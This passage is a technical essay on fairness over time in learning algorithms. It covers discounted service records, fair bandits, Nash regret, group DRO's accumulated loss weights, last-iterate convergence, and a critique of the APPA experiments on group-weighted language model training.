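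The learner without memory ended up giving both items to the two advantaged people every time, for a total benefit of 1.8 per step. Even without memory, it could have averaged about 1.86 by giving the items to the two people who valued them most at each step, which would also have given the other eight people 38% of the items. The experiment is therefore evidence of how well one algorithm learned in a million steps, more than of what each kind of memory makes possible.

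### A flaw in the ideal or in the learner?

A rule that doesn't have to be learned can easily use a complete record of the past. A two-line program could give each step's items to the two people with the lowest totals, and it would work as well after 10,000 steps as after 100. The voting rules and virtual queues in the earlier sections also keep records that can grow without limit. The experiment instead tried to learn a fair policy from such records, and that attempt failed.

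Kumar and Yeoh blame the poor results on the number of possible records. If we round each of ten records to the nearest whole unit, there are about $10^{40}$ combinations after 10,000 steps under perfect recall, but only about $10^{20}$ with a factor of 0.99. These figures overstate the difficulty, because a neural network doesn't have to learn each combination separately. But the learner had little practice with large records, since a million steps contain only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. In some settings, the methods that did badly still seemed to be improving when training stopped, and Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall might succeed with much more training.

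The reward was another problem, at least for Nash welfare, which was measured as the sum of the logarithms of the records. Giving a benefit of $u$ to someone whose record is $Z$ raises that sum by about $u/Z$. The fairness part of the reward is then about $0.9u/Z$ and the efficiency part is $0.1u$, so the two are equal when $Z$ is 9. With perfect recall and an even split of the items, records would reach roughly 1,000 by step 10,000, and fairness would count for about a hundredth as much as efficiency. With a factor of 0.99, the records would stay near 10. Perfect recall therefore also shifted the goal from fairness towards efficiency during the episode. This can't fully explain why perfect recall failed, because it also failed with the egalitarian reward, which doesn't shrink in the same way.

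Dividing the record by a large number probably wouldn't help, since Kumar and Yeoh had already scaled the inputs to their expected range. They also tried replacing totals with averages, which never exceed 1, but perfect recall still did much worse at 5,000 steps and beyond. By then, one more benefit of 1 changes a person's average by only 0.0002, so it is hard to learn which actions made things fairer.

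Evidence from a related problem suggests that rescaling can help but isn't enough on its own. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) trained PPO to choose which of several queues to serve. When the learner received raw queue lengths as input and a penalty for long queues, the queues grew out of control, and in one test about 40% of its actions served an empty queue. Compressing the lengths, for example by taking logarithms, helped a lot, but only with an extra reward for shortening the queues. With both changes, the learner matched or beat a strong hand-written rule in four of six settings.

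Logarithms suit queues better than service records. A good policy keeps queues short, but service totals grow under every policy, and when two people's totals are near 1,000, a gap of one unit shrinks to about 0.001 in the logarithm. Subtracting the lowest record from every record, as one of Alamdari and colleagues' memories does, is more promising. Records of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,003 become 0, 1 and 3, and the numbers stay small as long as the policy is reasonably fair. The subtraction doesn't affect an egalitarian rule, which depends only on the differences between records. It does affect Nash welfare, which treats records of 1 and 2 very differently from records of 1,001 and 1,002. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test this kind of memory, and Alamdari and colleagues tested it only in episodes of up to 100 steps.

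The practical case for forgetting is therefore strongest within a training run, which can have many thousands of steps but has no users with a claim to compensation. It hardly applies between releases, because perfect recall worked for about 500 rounds, equal to more than 40 years of monthly releases, and a developer can apply a written formula to the records instead of training a program to read them. Discounting the record of past releases needs a different reason, such as a moral one.

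### Never favoring a worse option

*Bandits* are a simpler learning problem, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and sees the reward from that option only. It has to try unfamiliar options to find out how good they are, but each try may bring less reward than a familiar option would have. Researchers measure this loss by *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and what it would have earned by always picking the best single option. Bandits matter here because much of the loss falls on the people the learner experiments on.

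In Joseph, Kearns and colleagues' *Fairness in Learning* (2016), the options are people, such as loan applicants from different populations. Under the paper's definition, an algorithm is fair if, with high probability, it never gives a worse applicant a higher chance of a loan than a better one, where "better" means a higher expected reward for the lender. The algorithm therefore has to give applicants equal chances until it has enough evidence to rank them.

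This rule uses the past only as evidence of how good each option is, and gives no credit for past treatment. An applicant whom the lender has turned down 50 times has no stronger claim than one it has never turned down. If two groups are equally good choices today, the algorithm must give them equal chances, so giving priority to the group with the worse history would itself be unfair.

The rule slows learning, even though the most profitable policy also never favors a worse applicant. Joseph and colleagues prove that with $k$ options, a fair algorithm may need on the order of $k^3$ rounds before it does well, while an unrestricted one needs about $k$. For ten options, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants.

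*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to problems where actions have lasting effects, and compares options by their long-term reward. A firm can then hire from a less familiar population at a short-term loss if this improves its workforce later. But the rule slows learning much more in this setting. For example, suppose there are 20 rooms in a row, all with the same reward except perhaps the last, which may have a larger one. Going right leads to the next room, and going left leads back to the first. Until the learner has seen the last room's reward, the two directions might be equally good, so it has to choose between them at random with equal probability. Reaching the last room requires going right 19 times in a row, which takes about a million steps on average, while an unrestricted learner could get there in 19.

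They consider relaxing the requirement during learning but warn that this could badly mistreat the people the algorithm learns from, especially if learning takes a long time or never ends. They prefer a compromise that forbids the algorithm from favoring an option only when it is substantially worse than another. For a developer, the warning applies to experiments on live users but not to steps inside a training run.

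### Nash welfare across groups

A second approach assumes that each option affects everybody, as a default style for a model's answers would. The learner picks an option at random, with probabilities set to give high Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the groups' expected benefits. Suppose style 1 is worth 1 to group A and nothing to group B, and style 2 is the reverse. Always using the same style makes the product zero, while choosing each style half the time makes it as large as possible.

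The learner uses past rounds to estimate these benefits, but it doesn't compensate for bad luck. If B loses five draws in a row, the sixth is still 50–50. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) contrasts this approach with earlier work that applies a welfare function to each party's expected total over all rounds.

The exact formula for combining the groups' benefits has a large effect on how fast the learner can improve. Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, maximize the product of the benefits, and their algorithm's total regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product for $N$ groups, and prove that the regret must then grow like $T^{(N-1)/N}$. With ten groups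 and 10,000 rounds, the average regret per round is on the order of 0.01 for the product and 0.4 for the geometric mean, ignoring constants.

The product of the groups' benefits and their geometric mean rank lotteries identically, but the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to benefits near zero. If nine groups have a benefit of 1, raising the tenth group's from 0 to 0.0001 raises the product by 0.0001 and the geometric mean by about 0.4. A learner needs many trials to estimate such small benefits accurately.

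Zhang and colleagues prove that if the benefits can change arbitrarily between rounds, no algorithm that sees only the results of the option it chose can learn well by either formula. An algorithm that sees the results of every option after each round can again achieve regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, even for the geometric mean. A developer who tests every candidate model on every group's data has this fuller feedback.

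### People who come only once

Both approaches so far allow for the same groups to come back round after round. In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, and curing the hundredth does nothing for the first. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure fairness between such patients by *Nash regret*:

$$\mu^* - \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}]\right)^{1/T}.$$

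Here $\mu^*$ is the average benefit of the best drug, $I_t$ is the drug that patient $t$ gets, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}]$ is that patient's expected benefit before the learner chooses a drug. Ordinary regret uses the arithmetic mean of these expected benefits, which can be high even if the first few patients fare terribly. Judging only the last patient's treatment ignores all the others. The geometric mean includes every patient and gives extra weight to those who do worst.

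Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that this formula measures patients' chances instead of the treatment they get. Suppose a good drug has a benefit of 0.8 and a bad one 0.1, and two trials have 100 patients each. In one trial, the first 20 patients get the bad drug. In the other, a coin toss decides which drug each of the first 40 gets. In both trials, everyone else gets the good drug.

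| | Bad drug for the first 20 | Coin toss for the first 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean of patients' chances | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean of the treatments given, averaged over possible trials | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The coin toss is clearly fairer by Barman and colleagues' measure, because it spreads the risk over more people. Ghosh's measure rates the two trials as equally fair, because about 20 people get the bad drug either way. Ghosh's measure is also more severe, because a single patient with zero benefit makes the whole product zero. Ghosh therefore has to assume that every drug does at least a little good.

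An algorithm can take early patients into account with little loss in performance. Barman and colleagues' algorithm chooses drugs at random at first, then picks the drug with the highest optimistic estimate. Its Nash regret shrinks nearly as fast as the best possible ordinary regret. Ghosh proves a similar result for the stricter measure, and *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends this research to options that share features.

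Nash regret doesn't give anybody priority for having fared badly before. The logarithm of the geometric mean is an average of one term per patient, and nothing done later can change the earlier terms. Aiming for low Nash regret protects people by limiting experiments in advance. That suits a developer who tests risky changes on visitors who may never return, since the developer may have no later chance to compensate them.

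*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) proposes a different rule, which protects people who arrive late. When a decision is made about someone, nobody before them should have received an unacceptably better deal. A shop looking for the most profitable price can therefore start high and lower it, but can raise it again only a little. The first customers pay the most, but the rule doesn't treat this as unfair because nobody had paid less when they bought.

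Most models have both returning and one-time users, and a developer could base the past discount factor on how many return. If a tenth of a group's users leave between each release and the next, a factor of 0.9 weights each past release by the share of its users who are still there to benefit. The factor is 1 if everyone stays and 0 if everyone is new each time. But people whom a model serves badly are likely to leave sooner, so a developer who set the factor separately for each group would forget past bad service to the worst-served groups fastest. Using one factor for all groups, based on how long well-served users stay, would avoid rewarding the developer for driving people away.

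## Cumulative losses in group-robust training

One widely used training method keeps a complete record of every group's losses and never discounts it, although its purpose has nothing to do with making up for the past. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues wrote the standard algorithm for group-robust training to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier trained normally got 97% of test images right overall but only 60% in its worst group.

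The algorithm starts from an equivalent problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_{g} w_g L_g(\theta).$$

For any given model, the weighted sum is highest when the group with the highest loss has all the weight, so the two problems have the same solution. The second version describes a game in which one player picks the model to lower the sum and the other picks the weights to raise it. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model:

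$$w_{g,t} = \frac{w_{g,t-1}\,e^{\eta_w L_g(\theta_t)}}{\sum_j w_{j,t-1}\,e^{\eta_w L_j(\theta_t)}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_g w_{g,t}\nabla L_g(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_w$ is a separate step size for the weights. The formulas apply when the developer measures every group's loss at every step. The original algorithm draws one group at random per step and updates only that group's weight, which has a similar effect over a longer run.

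Each weight contains the previous weight, which contains the one before it. If all groups start with equal weights, substituting back to the first step gives

$$w_{g,t} \propto \exp\left(\eta_w \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g(\theta_s)\right).$$

A group's weight depends on its total loss since training began, and a loss from the first step counts as much as one from the latest.

Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with fixed weights that favor small groups. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

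| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| Hair color in celebrity photos | 48% | 83% | 89% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 66% | 65% | 78% |

The gains depended on stopping training early or strongly penalizing large parameters. Without either, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so all groups had training losses close to zero and the weights made little difference. The comparison is good evidence for adjusting weights during training, but it doesn't show how much using past losses helps, because it didn't include a rule that adjusts weights using current losses alone.

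### Equal losses, unequal weights

Suppose group 2's loss is 0.2 higher than group 1's for 100 steps, and the two losses are equal from then on. Group 2's total loss is then 20 higher, so its weight is $e^{20\eta_w}$ times group 1's. With $\eta_w = 0.1$, the ratio is 7.4 and group 2 gets 88% of the weight. With $\eta_w = 0.01$, the ratio is 1.22 and group 2 gets 55%. After step 100, both totals grow at the same rate, so the ratio doesn't change.

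The ratio is a poor measure of a debt, although it looks like compensation. The same history produces a large or small preference depending on the step size, which developers choose because it trains well. The losses also occurred during training steps, not in released models, so there is nothing to compensate group 2 for.

A small example shows what the extra weight is for. Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and the losses are $L_1 = 4\theta^2$ and $L_2 = (1-\theta)^2$. Group 1 is best served at 0 and group 2 at 1. The highest loss is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$, where both groups have a loss of 0.44. With small steps, three rules end up here:

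| Rule | Group 2's weight | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Memoryless softmax, $\tau=1$ | 58% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Group DRO | 67% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The model stays at 1/3 only if group 2 has twice the weight of group 1. The memoryless softmax can't keep it there, because it gives equal weights whenever the losses are equal, and equal weights pull the model back towards group 1. Under group DRO, group 2's weight rises while its loss is higher and stops changing once the losses are equal. Group DRO reaches the weight group 2 needs by accumulating past losses.

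The best compromise doesn't depend on the groups' starting weights or past losses. If group 2 had started with a much higher weight, or had much higher losses early on, the model would still end up at 1/3. A developer who knew the right weights could set them to 1/3 and 2/3 at the first step and keep no record of losses. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such fixed weights exist whenever the losses are *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, for which the result can fail. In one example from Sagawa and colleagues, the best compromise has a highest loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a highest loss of 1.0.

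When two groups now have equal losses but one has more weight, that group may need the extra weight to keep the losses equal. The extra weight may instead be left over from an earlier phase of training, in which case it will push the model too far in that group's favor. A developer can find out which by continuing to train and checking whether the losses stay equal.

Even without memory, the worst-first rule would keep the model near the best compromise of 1/3 if the losses were exact and the steps small, because it would switch back and forth between the groups. But developers have only noisy estimates of the losses. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) reports that weights recalculated from scratch at each step fluctuated widely, so the researchers switched to running weights. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*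 (2023) reports similar swings, which smoothing prevented. Sagawa and colleagues also replaced an earlier method that picked the worst group at each step, because it was unstable in some settings.

### Why the method uses totals

The mathematical reason for using total losses is to keep regret low. The weight player's regret after $T$ steps, $R_w$, compares its score with the score from putting all the weight on the best single group throughout. That group is the one with the highest total loss, so keeping regret low requires tracking totals. The model player's regret, $R_\theta$, makes the same comparison with the best single model.

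Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, use these two regrets to bound how far group DRO is from the best compromise. Write $f(\theta,w)$ for the weighted sum of losses. By definition,

$$R_w = \max_g \sum_{t=1}^T L_g(\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta_t,w_t),$$

$$R_\theta = \sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta_t,w_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f(\theta,w_t).$$

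Adding the two lines cancels the score that the players actually achieved. Dividing by $T$ then gives

$$\max_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L_g(\theta_t) - \min_\theta f(\theta,\bar w) = \frac{R_w+R_\theta}{T},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights over all steps.

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the models. If the losses are convex, the average model's loss on each group is no higher than the average of the losses along the way, so the first term is at least $\max_g L_g(\bar\theta)$. The second term is at most the lowest highest loss that any model can reach, because a weighted average of losses never exceeds the highest of them. Therefore

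$$\max_g L_g(\bar\theta) - \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \leq \frac{R_w+R_\theta}{T}.$$

With suitable step sizes, each regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Four times as many steps halve it.

The constants in these bounds matter too. Suppose there are ten groups, losses lie between 0 and 1, gradients have length at most 1, and the parameters stay within distance 1 of zero. Sagawa and colleagues' bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 after about 1.3 million steps, while Soma and colleagues' first algorithm needs about 10,000 steps for the same guarantee. Much of the improvement comes from drawing groups in proportion to their weights instead of uniformly. A group with 5% of the weight comes up once in 20 steps on average, and its loss is then multiplied by 20 to keep the totals right on average. A second version of Soma and colleagues' algorithm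 comes within a constant factor of a limit that they prove no algorithm can beat.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, say that the proof in that analysis doesn't properly handle how the weight player's draws affect its later losses. Each draw determines which group the model trains on next, and so changes the losses that follow. The researchers reach nearly the same efficiency with a bandit algorithm designed for this dependence. For 100 languages, their method needs on the order of 100 times fewer examples than the original to come within a given distance of the best compromise. They also offer versions that don't require the developer to fix the length of training in advance, and one that minimizes the average of the $k$ highest losses, so that a single unusual group can't dominate the training.

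These algorithms estimate the totals more efficiently, but they don't make old losses count less.

### The average model and the last one

The guarantee applies to the average of the models over all steps, but developers normally ship the last one, which can be very different. Suppose the two groups' losses are $L_1 = 1+\theta$ and $L_2 = 1-\theta$, so the best compromise is $\theta=0$, with a loss of 1.0 for both groups. Training starts at $\theta=-0.5$, where group 1's loss is 0.5 and group 2's is 1.5, with equal weights and both step sizes at 0.01.

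After about 160 steps, the losses are equal. But group 2 has built up 73% of the weight by then, so the model keeps moving in its favor. About 160 steps later, the losses have swapped, with group 1 at 1.5 and group 2 at 0.5. The model then swings back, and the swings don't die out. The average model over a full cycle is very close to the best compromise, but the last model could be anywhere in the swing. In the earlier example the swings do die out because the losses are curved, so each further move towards one group lowers that group's loss by less and raises the other's by more.

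Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show that overshooting can be a serious problem even for improved methods. They study a version of the exponential update that reacts sooner because it counts the latest loss twice. The plain update's last step doesn't converge even in simple two-player games. The improved version's last step does converge, but for any length of time, they can construct a game with two options per player in which the players are still far from equilibrium after that time. One player's cumulative losses come to favor one option so heavily that the player sticks with it long after the other has become better. A method based on gradient steps, which loses old information faster, avoids this problem.

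An algorithm that uses running totals can still have a good last step. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) run such an algorithm in the background, while each player plays the average of the strategies the algorithm has suggested to it so far. The guarantee for the average therefore also applies to the last step. The method requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own strategy and in its opponents'. The payoff is linear in the group weights but not in a neural network's parameters.

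*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another method. At each step, both players make a bold trial move, then a cautious real move based on the other's trial. The weights are still exponentials of a running total, but the total consists of payoffs against trial moves, so each player responds to where the other is heading. In games with a unique equilibrium, once the players are close to it, their distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, though that percentage depends on the game and could be tiny. The method reaches good last steps without being a no-regret algorithm, so low regret and a good final model are separate goals.

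These results assume exact losses. With noisy losses, even methods designed to produce a good last step can fail to converge in very simple games. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, fix this by adding a small penalty on large values for both players, which gives the problem the curvature it lacked. For convex losses, the last model's error then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for the average model. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100 million steps for the last model and 10,000 for the average model.

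The penalty also makes the weights forget. Leaving aside the trial move and the rule that weights sum to one, a penalty of strength $\kappa$ changes the update to

$$w_{g,t} = (1-\eta_w\kappa)\,w_{g,t-1} + \eta_w L_g(\theta_t).$$

This is a discounted service record with a past discount factor of $1-\eta_w\kappa$. Researchers who wanted only a stable final model thus arrived at a rule of the same form as the one Kumar and Yeoh proposed for fairness over time.

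None of these guarantees covers a full neural network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proves the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for a related method, but only when the network's internal features are fixed. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a non-convex problem, but only for a single artificial neuron and only to within a constant factor of the best possible error. For large models, the no-regret argument is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

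Averaging a large network's parameters over a whole run would also include the nearly untrained models from the beginning. A more practical remedy is to save the model at several points, test each version on every group, and deploy the one that does best on its worst-served group. Sagawa and colleagues similarly chose how long to train based on worst-group accuracy in separate validation data.

### When the worst-served group changes

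Regret is measured against the best single choice for the whole run. If group 2 is worst served in the first half and group 1 in the second, a guarantee of low regret doesn't require the weights to follow the change. A stricter measure, *dynamic regret*, compares the player with the best choice at every step. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* points out that no algorithm can make its average dynamic regret shrink towards zero if losses can change arbitrarily.

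Undiscounted totals are especially slow to reflect a change in which group has the higher loss. If group 2's loss is 0.2 higher for 1,000 steps and group 1's is then 0.2 higher, the weights take another 1,000 steps to become equal again, at any constant step size. Lowering $\eta_w$ during training lengthens the delay, because each loss is multiplied by the current step size when it is added to the total. If $\eta_w$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an early gap counts ten times as much as a late one, whereas a discount on past losses would make the early gap count less.

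Two common ways to speed up the response are to discount the totals and to use a *fixed-share* update, which blends a small equal share into the weights after every step so that no group's weight gets too close to zero. The table compares them in the same example, with $\eta_w = 0.1$.

| Rule | Ratio of weights after 1,000 steps | Further steps until the weights are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted totals | 485 million | 1,000 |
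| Fixed share, blending in 0.1% per step | 40 | About 150 |
| Totals with a past discount factor of 0.99 | 7.4 | 69 |
| Memoryless softmax, $\tau=1$ | 1.2 | None |

Panaganti and colleagues use a form of discounting to train language models on reasoning problems. They keep a moving average of each difficulty group's loss and use the exponential of that average to set the group's weight, without multiplying by the old weight. This suits difficulty groups because their members change as the model improves.

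Faster forgetting can leave the groups with unequal losses. In the example with curved losses, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\eta_w=0.1$ make the losses settle at 0.40 for group 1 and 0.47 for group 2, instead of 0.44 for both. Once losses stop changing, a discounted total is a multiple of the current loss, so the rule acts like a memoryless softmax, here with $\tau=10$. It can then give group 2 extra weight only while group 2's loss is higher. Undiscounted totals can keep the losses equal with unequal weights, but they adapt slowly when the right weights change.

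Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, had a different reason to limit the effect of totals. They trained speech recognition models on several languages, using a loss that tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although the models recognized it better than most of the other languages. A language whose loss always stays the highest eventually takes all the weight. Their update divides each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, $\alpha$:

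$$w_{g,t} \propto w_{g,t-1}\exp\left(\frac{\eta_w L_g(\theta_t)}{w_{g,t-1}+\alpha}\right).$$

A group's loss adds less to its weight when that weight is already large, so if two groups have equal losses, the one with the lower weight catches up. If one group starts with 7.4 times the other's weight, both losses are 1.0, $\eta_w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the ratio of their weights falls to 2.7 in about 150 steps and continues towards 1.

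If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where $w_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, so earlier losses eventually stop affecting them. With losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, groups A, B and C would get 6%, 33% and 61% of the weight, whereas the standard update would eventually give C all of it. In the speech experiments, the new method lowered the error rate for the worst-served language in all five sets of languages, by up to 47%. The method also balanced the length of recordings in each batch, so smoothing the weights may account for only part of the gain over group DRO.

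### Is standard group DRO stateless?

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard update as "stateless with respect to longer-horizon group difficulty". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the paper's own formula multiplies each group's old weight by the exponential of its new loss. After repeated updates, each group's weight therefore depends on the total of all its past losses.

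The description is accurate if it refers only to the loss that enters the update, which the standard method computes from the current batch alone, without smoothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the opposite mistake by describing the weights as an exponential moving average. A moving average gradually discounts old values, which the standard update doesn't do.

Fodeh and colleagues replace the raw loss with a moving average, partly because a small batch may contain few examples from a group, or none. This does less to the standard update than it might seem to, because adding up many noisy losses already averages out much of the noise. If $\tilde L_t$ is the smoothed loss at step $t$ and the latest loss makes up a fraction $\rho$ of it, then

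$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \tilde L_t - \sum_{t=2}^{T} L_t = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\big(\tilde L_1 - \tilde L_T\big).$$

With $\rho=0.1$, if the smoothed loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the smoothed total is 9 higher than the unsmoothed total, whether the fall takes 100 steps or 10,000. Smoothing delays each loss's effect on the total but doesn't remove it.

Two other parts of *STaR-DRO* change the record more. The method divides each group's smoothed loss by the average across the groups in the batch, so the high losses of early training don't dominate. It also replaces the exponential with a formula that can set a group's weight to exactly zero. When that group's loss next pushes its weight up, the weight rises from zero, however long the loss was low before. The floor at zero in a virtual queue works the same way, since it stops a group that has received more than its guaranteed share from building up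 a surplus that would later count against it.

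## Experiments with history-based weights in language model training

In 2026, three research teams trained language models with weights based on past results, and all three teams' methods usually did better than the simpler rules they tried. But a rule that favors badly served groups might beat a plain average even if it uses only current results. To find out whether the past results helped, a team has to run the same rule again without them.

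### Predicting how groups answer surveys

The model in *APPA* learns to predict survey answers. One dataset has 2,554 questions from international surveys by the Pew Research Center, and each country is a group. The other, OpinionQA, covers groups within the United States, such as Protestants, Republicans and people with high incomes. The prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose, without naming one, so the model has to give one answer for everybody. A separate small model predicts each group's answers, and the group's reward is the similarity between that prediction and the language model's output.

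The method turns its smoothed record of each group's rewards into a weight, $\alpha_g$, which is highest for the group with the lowest record. It then combines the groups' rewards for each answer, $r_g$, into one:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right).$$

Group $g$'s influence on the gradient update is proportional to $\alpha_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}$. The exponential factor grows with the group's current reward, so it slightly favors groups that the model serves well now. If two groups have equal records and current rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the better-served group gets 55% of the influence. The priority for badly served groups therefore comes entirely from their records.

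That priority fades quickly once two groups receive equal rewards. At the method's temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between their records gives one group about 7.4 times the other's weight, but after ten rounds of equal rewards the ratio falls to 1.24. If each round uses one batch of 96 questions, a run on the international data has about 100 rounds, so a group's record mostly reflects a small, recent part of the run.

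To decide when the groups' rewards are equal enough to ignore the record, the method divides the standard deviation of the rewards on each question by their mean, and it calculates a fairness index from the results:

$$\text{index} = \text{average over questions of } \frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}.$$

An index of 0.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. At or above that value, the method takes a plain average, so the fading record matters only while something else, such as a third group that is still behind, keeps the index lower.

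### Better scores, but no run without the record

The researchers trained three small models on two tasks, predicting what share of a group picks each answer and ranking the answers by popularity. They compared their method with training on the average reward and on the minimum reward. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score, both from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model | Average reward | Minimum reward | *APPA* |
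|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | **0.861 / 0.843** |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | **0.848 / 0.834** |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | **0.824 / 0.809** |
| Shares, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | **0.872 / 0.842** |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | **0.872 / 0.841** |
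| Ranking, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | **0.511 / 0.461** |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | **0.536 / 0.487** |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | **0.442 / 0.429** |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | **0.518** / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / **0.294** | **0.499** / 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / **0.237** | **0.450** / 0.230 |

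In the twelfth combination, Qwen3-0.6B predicting shares for US groups, the history-based rule did worse than training on the minimum reward, with an average score of 0.780 against 0.823. The researchers suggest that a model this small responds too weakly to the reward for the weights to steer it. That may be right, but the same model did better under the history-based rule on the international data.

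The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-served group over training on the average. This figure comes from Gemma-2-2B's ranking of countries' answers, where the worst score was 0.461 instead of 0.359. But before any of this training, the model already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. A first round of fine-tuning on each question's most common answer lowered the worst score to 0.329, so much of the later gain recovered that loss.

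In three of the five rows on answer shares, the minimum rule did worse than the plain average on worst-group scores, even though it should be a strong rival on that measure. An earlier paper by the same team suggests a reason. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) defines the minimum separately for each question, so the rule helps whichever group is worst off on that question, and that group may change from one question to the next. The worst-group score instead averages each group's results over all questions and then takes the lowest average. The history-based rule also averages over questions before it sets its weights, so its target is closer to what the test measures. A memoryless rule that used each group's average reward in the current batch would share this advantage.

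*APPA* doesn't include that comparison in its main results or appendices. The researchers tested only one value each for the smoothing, the temperature and the threshold, and left a wider search for future work. They also didn't try a fixed, moderate preference for the worst-off, which lies between the average and the minimum. The results favor the full method over two simple rules, but any part of it could be responsible for the advantage. The tables give one figure per setting, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

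The threshold alone can determine whether the record has any effect. Srewa and colleagues switched to plain averaging once the index reached 0.9. In the newer experiments on countries' answer shares, all three models started reinforcement learning with an index of about 0.94, and it rose under every rule. With the old threshold, the method would probably have used plain averaging throughout.

### Question by question or on average

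For Gemma-2-2B on countries' answer shares, the fairness index rose from 0.939 in the original model to 0.999 under *APPA*, but the worst-served country went from 0.010 below the average to 0.018 below it. That gap can widen even when every group's score rises. The two measures can move in different directions because the index counts the gap on each question, while the averages let a country's lead on one question offset its shortfall on another. Apparently, the original model served different countries badly on different questions, and training reduced those swings but left a slightly larger consistent gap.

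A developer concerned about repeated neglect of the same group would want to know about the steady gap, but the paper's charts of individual groups show little about it. All eight countries shown for Gemma-2-2B score 0.88 or 0.89, above the overall average of 0.861, so the worst-served countries are missing.

All these scores come from the final step, which is the right one to judge in a training run. A larger limitation is that the test compares the trained model with predictions from the same small model that supplied the rewards. If the small model predicts a group's opinions badly, that group could get a high score and still disagree with the answers.

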